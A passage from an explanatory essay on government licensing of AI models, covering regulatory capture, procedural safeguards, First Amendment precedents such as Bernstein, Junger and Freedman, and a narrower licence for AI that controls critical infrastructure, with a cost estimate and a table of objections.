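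Companies may also gain influence over the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. A regulator that depends on fees from five large developers has some reason to keep them happy. Malgieri and Pasquale's solution to the staffing problem could therefore make capture more likely, unless the law fixed the fees and guaranteed the agency's budget.

The usual safeguards are published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and an appeal to a court. Congress could also give the decision to a board whose members serve fixed terms, and have the law expire on a set date unless renewed. Lawfare points out that laws without an expiry date tend to stay in force. These measures make abuse easier to prove and reverse, but they don't prevent it completely, because an official who refuses a licence for an improper reason can still give a legitimate one in writing. The Center for Data Innovation cites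 the rule that former national security officials must submit their books to the government before publication. That system is much narrower than AI licensing, but it has still led to years of disputes about delay and censorship.

The best reply comes from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. But after the government intervened in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases that summer, it judged informal control worse than a formal licence, because informal control has almost none of the usual safeguards and Congress hasn't set its limits. It wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks.

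A licence would create a dangerous new power if the government had no other means of stopping a model, but if officials can already do so informally, a statute can restrict that power as well as grant it. Licensing would only improve matters if the same law barred officials from stopping models informally, because otherwise they would have both powers.

#### Free speech and prior permission

In the United States, a licence might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. Americans for Prosperity calls AI licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech". Whether courts would agree depends partly on which part of an AI system the licence covers.

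The closest precedent involves encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. He sued, and a federal court in California agreed that his source code, the version that people write and read, was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only machines use, and the litigation ended without a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

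Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI:

- Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them.
- Weights are probably not protected, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person.
- A model's answers are probably protected as the speech of the person who uses it, and people also have a right to receive information.

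The last point complicates a licence to release a model, even if the weights have no protection. Mark and Scher still expect courts to allow such a licence as an "administrative prior restraint", a system of prior permission with enough safeguards for applicants. They expect much more trouble for a rule requiring permission to publish AI research. The government would then have to show that the publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

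Malgieri and Pasquale compare AI licences to permits for parades. A city can require a permit to keep the streets safe, as long as it doesn't favour one side's marches. They cite a 2021 ruling in Illinois about Clearview AI, a company that identifies people from photographs of their faces. Clearview claimed a constitutional right to collect and analyse the images. The court applied a fairly moderate test, because the state's privacy law restricted the activity regardless of the message being expressed.

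A licence that limits a model's ability to break into computers would fit this comparison well, but one that limits political misinformation would not, because officials would have to judge what the model says. An American law should therefore cover only physical and technical dangers.

The burden of proof might be a problem even then. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, holding that a censor must act quickly and must prove in court that a film may be banned. If judges treated AI models like films, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, so licensing could not shift the burden of proof to developers in the way Malgieri and Pasquale want. The Court has been less strict about ordinary business licences, so the outcome is uncertain. Mark and Scher add that a regulator would need clear authority from Congress,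 because courts don't let agencies claim such important powers under a vague older law.

### A licence only for AI that controls infrastructure

Several of these objections are much weaker if the licence covers only AI that controls critical infrastructure. One reason is that the harm is easier to establish. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and estimates of the American losses ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. One cause was a fault in an Ohio utility's alarm software, which left its operators unaware that power lines were failing. The software wasn't AI, but a faulty AI controller could do similar damage.

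Compensation may also be hard to get, even from a company that could afford it. A tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the New York blackout of 1977 sued the electricity company. The state's highest court ruled against him in 1985 because his landlord, not he, was the company's customer for the lighting on the stairs. The judges wanted to limit the company's liability.

The inequality is also easier to satisfy. Suppose again that one controller in 50 is dangerous and that the regulator refuses a tenth of safe ones. A dangerous controller does $5 billion of harm. A safe one is worth only $50 million, because the grid company can keep using its older software, and for the same reason a delay costs only $10 million. The cost is then:

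$10m + 0.98 × 0.1 × $50m = $14.9m

A regulator that catches a fifth of dangerous controllers prevents $20 million of harm per application, so even the weak tests that failed for frontier models would be good enough here. But this depends on how many controllers are dangerous. If the regulator catches half of the dangerous ones, the licence costs more than the harm it prevents once fewer than about one controller in 167 is dangerous, and ordinary engineering may already keep the share below that.

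| Objection | Against a licence for frontier models | Against a licence for infrastructure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can't set a standard | Strong, because the uses are unknown | Weak, because engineers know the task and can test the brake |
| Delay costs too much | Strong unless reviews take weeks | Weak where older software still works |
| Licences protect large companies | Fairly strong | Fairly strong for small utilities and suppliers |
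| Cloud sellers would benefit | Fairly strong | Stronger if small utilities can't license their own servers |
| Open research would suffer | Strong for open weights | Very weak, because anyone may study the software |
| China would catch up | Uncertain | Very weak |
| Licences restrict speech | Uncertain | Very weak, because a command to a valve expresses no opinion |
| Officials could abuse the power | Strong | Weaker, because utilities already need many permits |

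Guha and colleagues' doubts about a single AI agency also support the narrower rule. They note that existing agencies know their industries, and that a new body might duplicate their work without matching their expertise. An electricity regulator knows what a safe grid looks like, so it would have less to learn than an agency that had to judge every use of a general-purpose model.

The objection about cloud sellers is more serious because many water utilities are tiny. If a village waterworks can't afford to license its own server room, it will have to rent space from a large cloud company or give up the AI. Separate standards for small sites would help, but the authority would then have to decide how much less safety a village should accept.

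The narrower licence also makes the second premise harder to defend. Regulators already inspect utilities and can order repairs, so they could require a safety brake and a tested fallback without issuing licences. A licence would add a check before the controller starts operating. That check matters most where the first failure could be a disaster, as on a national grid, and much less where a fault would only leave a storage tank half empty.

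The narrower licence also wouldn't reduce the danger of somebody using a frontier model to attack a power company from outside. The attacker wouldn't need to run the model on the company's computers, so the company could comply with every condition of its licence and still lose control of its grid.
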